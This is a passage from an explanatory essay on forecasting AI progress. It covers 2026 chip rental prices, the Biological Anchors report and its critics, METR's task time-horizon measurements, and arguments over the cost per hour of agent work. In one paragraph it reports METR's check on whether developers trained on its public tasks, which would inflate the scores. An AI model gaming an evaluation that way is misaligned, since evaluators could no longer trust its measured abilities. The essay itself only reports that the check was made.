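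Rents for AI chips rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in the first half of the year, reported that six months earlier most observers had expected a steep fall. By the time it was published, customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. The cloud company Nebius raised its rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from October, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026). In November Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said that customers were renewing long leases on chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price, according to *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 东方财富网.

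Not every index shows a rise of that size, because each one tracks something different:

| Rental price per chip-hour | Earlier | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newest chips, posted price | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| Chips from 2020–2023, posted price | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Older chips, posted price | $1.77 | $1.06 |
| H100, advertised price | | $3.53 |
| H100, actual transactions | | $2.74 |

The first three rows come from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* and compare October 2024 with November 2026. The rise for the newest chips exaggerates the shortage, because that group gained more powerful chips between those dates. The H100 figures for mid-October come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

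Applying these rents to a past training run changes its estimated cost. At $2.74 an hour, Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours would cost about $670 million instead of $490 million, and at the advertised price nearly $870 million. The amortised method does not reflect these price changes. It assumes that a $30,000 chip bought in 2023 is worth about $11,000 three years later, but in 2026 customers were paying more to keep using it.

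Packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor, limited chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI estimates that memory makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips in 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. This increase doesn't prove that memory became more expensive, because newer chips also carry more of it. But Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing for its next financial year.

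The silicon shortage that kept solar panel prices high ended when refiners built more plants. Memory makers also have a strong reason to build more plants. If they do, a forecast that starts from 2026 chip rental prices will be too high.

### How Biological Anchors worked

The most influential forecast to use training costs is *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra first guessed how much computing it would take to train such a system, using several comparisons with biology. Some started from the computing power of a human brain, and another counted the computing done by the brains of every animal in evolutionary history.

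Cotra then forecast how fast effective compute would grow. Effective compute is the computation used in training, multiplied by gains in how efficiently algorithms use it:

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic progress

If a company doubles its spending, buys chips that deliver 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, and uses methods that need half the computing, its effective compute grows sixfold. The forecast date is the year effective compute reaches the amount needed. Cotra's median forecast was in the 2050s.

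The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the result in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He used figures that John Crox had compiled in 2025 from Epoch AI's data and from its projections for the next few years:

| Growth per year | Cotra's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
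| **Effective compute** | **3.6-fold** | **10.7-fold** |
| After five years | 600-fold | 140,000-fold |

(The 2.8 comes from dividing 3.6 by 1.3. It is a coincidence that 3.6 appears in both columns.)

Cotra's report was close on spending and chip prices. It left out the length of training runs, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. But algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the yearly error, measured on a logarithmic scale. After five years the forecast was too low by a factor of about 230. If Cotra had used the right rate of algorithmic progress and changed nothing else, the gap would have been less than fourfold.

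In Cotra's formula each missed doubling counts in full, whereas in a solar price forecast it leaves out only one learning step.

The growth rate also has a large effect on forecast dates. Alexander puts the gap between the models of 2020 and human-level AI at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. Closing it takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's dates were later than this division gives because she allowed for much larger requirements and for growth to slow down.

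### One study of an easy task

Cotra took the rate of algorithmic progress mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. In 2012 a model called AlexNet set a record at sorting photographs into categories. Hernandez and Brown trained six later models until each matched AlexNet's score, and recorded how much computing each needed. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times less than AlexNet. The computing required halved about every 16 months, so efficiency rose roughly 1.7-fold a year.

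Progress looks slow on a task like this because researchers have already found the easy savings. Alexander reports that later research found the apparent rate of progress can vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Companies that train the largest models are working on the hardest tasks. The price of running models also falls fastest for scores that models have only just reached.

The study explains only part of the error, though. Cotra lowered its rate of 1.7-fold to about 1.3-fold, and on a logarithmic scale that adjustment makes up nearly a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0. Cotra had sensible reasons for lowering it. Researchers could work directly on the study's narrow, well-defined test, but nobody could yet do that for human-level AI, and a general system might need progress on several problems at once. A second source, on progress in six areas of computing, also suggested halving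 times of 13 to 36 months. The report gave no arguments for a higher estimate.

Cotra acknowledged this weakness, writing "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Of the model's four main parts, Cotra had spent the least time on this one.

The faster rate also makes DeepSeek's figure less surprising. If the computing needed for a given result falls threefold a year and a dollar buys 49% more computing each year, the cost of matching GPT-4 falls about 14-fold in 21 months, which is the gap between the two models' final training runs at cloud prices. The close match is partly luck, since both costs are rough and the models weren't equally capable, but DeepSeek's figure is about what the trends imply.

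### The critics and the defence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the method when the report came out. He thought counting the operations in brains could not show how much computing human-level AI needed. He also expected somebody to find a new approach to AI that the formula did not account for, as inventors had done with aeroplanes. In 1900 no amount of money could buy a working aeroplane, but by 1920 many people could build one. Because researchers would look hard for such a shortcut, he expected human-level AI to arrive earlier than Cotra forecast.

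The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole report depended on one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper as Moore's law predicts. He added that its forecast of algorithmic progress was based on a single paper about image classifiers.

Alexander thinks both critics were partly right. Nostalgebraist picked the wrong assumption as the crucial one, but the side remark identified the number that caused the error. Yudkowsky was right that the dates were too late, but by 2026 no new approach had replaced scaling existing methods, and progress had stayed fairly smooth and measurable. Alexander defends Cotra by arguing that the model's structure was sound and one bad input made its forecast wrong. With Epoch AI's growth rates, an updated version of the model gives 2030, which is close to what many forecasters now expect. He also argues that the odd comparisons with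 evolution did little harm, because the highest and lowest estimates cancelled out and removing them barely changes the result.

Reasoning models were arguably the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. They let GPT-5 outperform a model trained with more computation, partly by using more computation for each answer, and Cotra's model tracked only training computation. Defenders of her model can answer that this was a one-time gain. Companies can't keep multiplying the computation used for each answer, because the answer soon costs more than paying a person.

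Another reply is that averaging estimates helps when they all measure the same thing with random errors. If some of them have no connection to the answer, a sensible average is luck, and extremes that cancel out are not evidence for the estimates in the middle. A chain of guesses is accurate only when every guess is off by a modest factor, and nobody can say how far off an estimate based on evolution might be.

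Even with better growth rates, Alexander's defence can only compare Cotra's corrected forecast with other people's forecasts, because 2030 hasn't arrived. Only her forecast of growth in effective compute can be checked so far, and the growth she predicted was far too slow. Her estimate of how much computing human-level AI needs remains untested.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the more practical criticism that Cotra's model was overconfident because she used single values for quantities, such as algorithmic progress, that should have had ranges. The model put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as the current median. A range of 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year for algorithmic progress would have shown readers that this input alone could move the result by more than a decade.

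### The seven questions applied to training

The table below applies the questions to Cottier and colleagues' projection of the cost of the largest training run and to Cotra's forecast of the rate of algorithmic progress. Here a "yes" counts in favour of the trend continuing, and the question about a floor becomes one about any limit on further growth.

| | Cost of the largest run, 2024 | Algorithmic progress, 2020 |
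|---|---|---|
| On sale or in routine use | Yes | Partly |
| Same unit throughout | Partly | No |
| Long record | Partly | No |
| Small and repeated | No | Yes |
| Far from any credible limit | Unclear | Unclear |
| Measured figures | Partly | Yes |
| Causes can continue | Partly | Yes |
| **Result** | Roughly on trend, but hard to check | Far too slow |

Cotra's 2020 forecast failed because it measured progress towards human-level AI by the computing needed to match an old image classifier. A forecaster who noticed the mismatch should have widened the range, but could not easily have known which way the error would go, since Cotra had good reasons to guess the opposite of what happened.

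Final training runs are more like nuclear plants than solar panels, because each one is huge and a company does only a few a year. But companies use most of their research computing for smaller experiments, which they can repeat many times. This may be why algorithms improve so quickly while final training runs become more expensive.

The growth in spending has clearer limits. Investment at five of the largest technology companies was on track to exceed the cash from their businesses by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so further growth increasingly depends on borrowing. Lenders have been willing so far. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres that Anthropic announced when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. Training runs also can't keep getting longer for many more years. If the largest run costs $1.1 billion in January 2027 and the cost keeps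 growing 2.4-fold a year, it will reach $1 trillion in 2034.

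## The length of tasks AI can complete

Biological Anchors predicted how fast the inputs to AI would grow, because in 2020 nobody had a good scale for what AI could do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models independently of the companies that build them, proposed one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The scale rates an AI by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. The longest time horizon has grown from a few seconds in 2019 to about a working week in 2026, and forecasters now extend this curve much as energy planners extend the price curve for solar panels.

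### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If METR has no reliable times, a researcher estimates the length. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and a program usually marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

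For each model, METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. A model with an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 would complete 82% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can complete, not how long it can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A 50% success rate also covers widely varying results on individual tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it completed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

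The people whose work METR times also start without background knowledge of the project, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code would finish sooner, so a two-hour horizon equals less than two hours of that person's work.

### Seven months, then about four

METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and possibly faster since 2024, but only a few recent models supported the faster rate. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but for models released since 2023 it was about 131 days, or 4.3 months.

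| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | autumn 2026 | about a working week |

The 95% range for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. For most models, the range is roughly a factor of two in either direction.

The last figure comes from a newer set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information and gives the figure of a working week for GPT-6 Astra, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

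If a working week is 40 hours, the record rose eightfold in the year after Opus 4.5, doubling every four months. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from Opus 4.5 would have given about 16 hours.

### Forecasts in both directions

On 14 January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. The old trend implied a little under 20 hours. She raised that to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and gave a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

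Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later. In March, Cotra withdrew the forecast as much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. The 12-hour estimate was only half of her median forecast, but ten months remained, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that were longer than eight hours at least once each.

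Her first forecast was too low, but the November figure is only about 1.7 times higher and is at the top of her range. Her revised forecast looks too high, because the record would have to rise 2.5-fold in six weeks to pass 100 hours by the end of December. Neither comparison is exact, since METR's November tasks differ from those she had in mind.

A second forecast failed faster. It covered models working without writing out their reasoning, which makes long tasks much harder. Researchers using data up to April 2026 predicted that the time horizon for such work could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The same group's *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. The test tasks were almost too easy for the model, so the estimate is very uncertain, but even its lower limit of 8 minutes exceeds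 the 2028 figure.

Some people expected too much progress in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of that. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024.

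### Why the unit weakens at the top

The roughly 230 tasks take from one second to more than 20 hours, and none takes longer than 30 hours. Once a model can do most of the long tasks, small differences in its results greatly change the fitted horizon. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

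In March 2026 METR tested how much its own choices affected the results. The largest shifts for recent models were:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake that flattened the curves | up to 20% lower |
| Fitting other reasonable curves | up to 35% lower |
| Using only private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
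| Correcting for errors in task lengths | perhaps 30% lower, from 0 to 60% |

The effects of these changes overlap, so they can't be added together. METR found that reasonable choices mostly gave results within the published ranges, and it considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the statistics.

Better results can lower a model's estimated time horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which made its fitted curve slope more gently and reach 50% success at a longer task length. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

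The private tasks matter because developers could, in principle, train on the public ones. Without the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 is 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning problems that require the model to optimise something. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine.

The trend in early 2026 looks very different depending on those few problems. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5. If the length of tasks AI can complete rose from 5 hours to 12 in that time, it was doubling about every two months, which would have been a dramatic acceleration, but if it rose to 7 hours 11 minutes, it was doubling every four and a half months, close to the existing trend.

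The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempt times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Because the data are this noisy, the lengths of the longest tasks are likely to be overestimated, which makes the best models look better than they are.

Errors of this sort affect the doubling time less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every task is half as long as METR estimates, every horizon halves and the growth rate stays the same. The exception is an error that grows with task length. For instance, METR may have used stronger people for the harder tasks,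 which the reanalysis could not test without more data from METR.

Multiplying a task's length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from data how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. The relation was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore a much smaller step in difficulty than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth in time horizons as models passed through the flat region may have come from the time scale rather than from faster improvement in the models.

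### Straight lines and freelance jobs

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, on which progress is a straight line. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

The same progress can look linear in index points and exponential in hours. At 14 points a year and one doubling every 131 days, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about five index points. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has a true interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. Index points and hours can both rank models, but neither can show whether AI is really improving exponentially. Forecasts in either unit can still be checked against the next measurement.

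The index has been predictable so far, within wide limits. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to data from before September 2026, gives 168 when extended to 12 November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November, which is at the top of the range and about five months ahead of the line. The record had been slightly below the line in mid-August, so progress came in a jump. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) put OpenAI's newest model roughly level with Fable.

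The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI's work on real, paid freelance projects is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. That 16-fold rise can't be repeated over the next year, because the score can't exceed 100%.

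GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% in the same Anthropic results, so a model with a time horizon of a working week still failed to match the professional on about four projects in five. METR's tasks have clear goals and an automatic check, while a freelance client expects a finished product. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result.

The November update added some tasks of this less tidy kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, and METR staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

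Companies' own records show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A model with a 40-hour horizon and the gentle curve in the example above should complete more than 80% of three-hour tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons projected from METR's trend are 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's own work and 41 times longer than those in Google's. This comparison overstates the gap. Naam converted the models' capabilities-index scores into hours instead of using METR's measurements of those models, and critics replied that the index may be the wrong basis. They also pointed out that some tasks in the companies' data may be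 impossible for anyone. OpenAI's researchers know their projects well, so they may get more done in two hours than METR's newcomers do. Even so, a forecaster who wants to know when AI will do a week of ordinary research should not take the date from METR's curve.

### Ord's argument that each hour costs more

METR reports the best a model can do, almost regardless of expense. Toby Ord asked in December 2025 whether the longer horizons were being bought with rising spending. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, defines an hourly cost:

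hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's time horizon / length of that task in human hours

If the horizon triples and the cost of the task triples, the hourly cost stays the same, and AI stays as competitive with people as before. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, the trend still shows what AI can do, but it becomes a worse guide to what is affordable.

METR couldn't simply supply the costs, because it runs each model until more computing stops helping and often goes well past that point. Ord instead used a METR chart of the horizon each model reaches at different levels of spending per task. He marked the point where each model was cheapest per human hour, which he called its sweet spot. He also marked a saturation point, where 10% more spending adds only 1% to the horizon. Some of the hourly costs he read from the chart were:

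| | Cheaper point | Near the model's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |
| Human engineer | $120 | $120 |

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord found "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use would lag further and further behind METR's trend.

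He acknowledged that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated OpenAI's prices from those of o1, an especially expensive model. Since o3 and GPT-5 are the most expensive points on the chart, much of the upward slope depends on that estimate. Epoch AI objected that he looked only at models that were the best available on release, not at the cheaper ones that later matched them.

### The reply from METR's data

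A 2026 analysis linked from Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* used METR's records of individual attempts and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, it divided what the AI cost by what a person would have cost, using successful attempts at tasks close to the model's horizon. The typical ratio for current leading models was about 3%, with no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

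It then tested models on a limited budget by counting only successes that cost less than a set fraction of the human's pay. The horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months both with no limit and with limits as low as 1/32 of the human cost, so rising spending can't explain most of the trend in these data.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that longer tasks also cost more when people do them. If a new model completes longer tasks at the same small fraction of the human cost, its developers have improved the model, and users aren't paying more for each hour of work.

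The two calculations define the cost of a task differently. Ord's chart shows the most that METR would let a model spend on any one task. Because the curve is fitted to all tasks together, GPT-5 must succeed on some tasks of four hours or more to reach a two-hour horizon. The budget has to be large enough for those tasks, but Ord divides it by the two-hour horizon. The reply uses what the model actually spent, and GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29. By its estimate, Ord's method overstates the hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

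Customers also pay for failed attempts. Suppose GPT-5 tries 90-minute tasks, for which an engineer would charge $180. Half the attempts succeed at $1.29 each, and the other half use up a $10 budget and fail. Each success then costs $11.29, or 6% of the engineer's price. With a budget of $240, which Ord's figures imply for two-hour tasks, failures that ran to the limit would make each success cost more than the engineer. The reply therefore holds only if failures stop well short of the budget. In METR's records, they mostly do. Including failed attempts noticeably raised the typical cost for the older reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3, but left it about the same for most other models.

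The reply is more convincing on the trend because it measures actual spending and covers more and newer models. Its 3% figure is less certain. It estimated costs from total token counts and list prices, and models may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for them. The figure also leaves out the cost of a person checking the result, which matters when half the attempts fail.

METR has since proposed an "expenditure horizon", which measures in dollars how cost-effective agents are compared with people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the early results, from a contest to train a small language model quickly, underwhelming, but notes that newer models could change them.

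### The seven questions applied to time horizons

The forecast to test is that the time horizon will keep doubling about every four months. As with training costs, a "yes" answer is evidence that the trend will continue.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On sale or in routine use | Yes | METR mostly tests models that anyone can use |
| Same unit throughout | Partly | METR has changed its tasks twice, and human hours are noisy |
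| Long record | Partly | Seven years in all, but under three at the faster rate |
| Small and repeated | Partly | Training runs are huge, but new models appear every few months |
| Far from any credible limit | Unclear | Nobody knows of a limit on checkable tasks |
| Measured figures | Partly | Reliable up to about 16 hours on the older tasks |
| Causes can continue | Unclear | See below |

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded, drove much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. It works best where a computer can check the answer. Companies did little of this training at first, so they could multiply it many times over within two years. Once it takes up a large share of their computing, they can't expand it as fast, and the length of tasks AI can complete might go back to doubling every seven months. Reinforcement learning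 is also harder to apply to tasks that need judgement, where success takes longer to confirm.

Progress could speed up instead, because AI now helps build AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its own benchmark index have improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence.

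The forecast depends heavily on which pace continues. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the trends give these horizons for the end of 2027:

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | about 13 working weeks |
| 4.3 months | about 9 working weeks |
| 7 months | about 4 working weeks |

The starting figure could also easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is more than the difference between the first two rows.

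At those lengths, the unit may become much less meaningful. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully split a one-hour debugging job among several people, but a month-long software project usually divides into parts that a team can work on at the same time. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might handle projects of almost any size, with some agents managing the others. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might take two months. A colleague has suggested instead measuring the calendar time a large human team would need.
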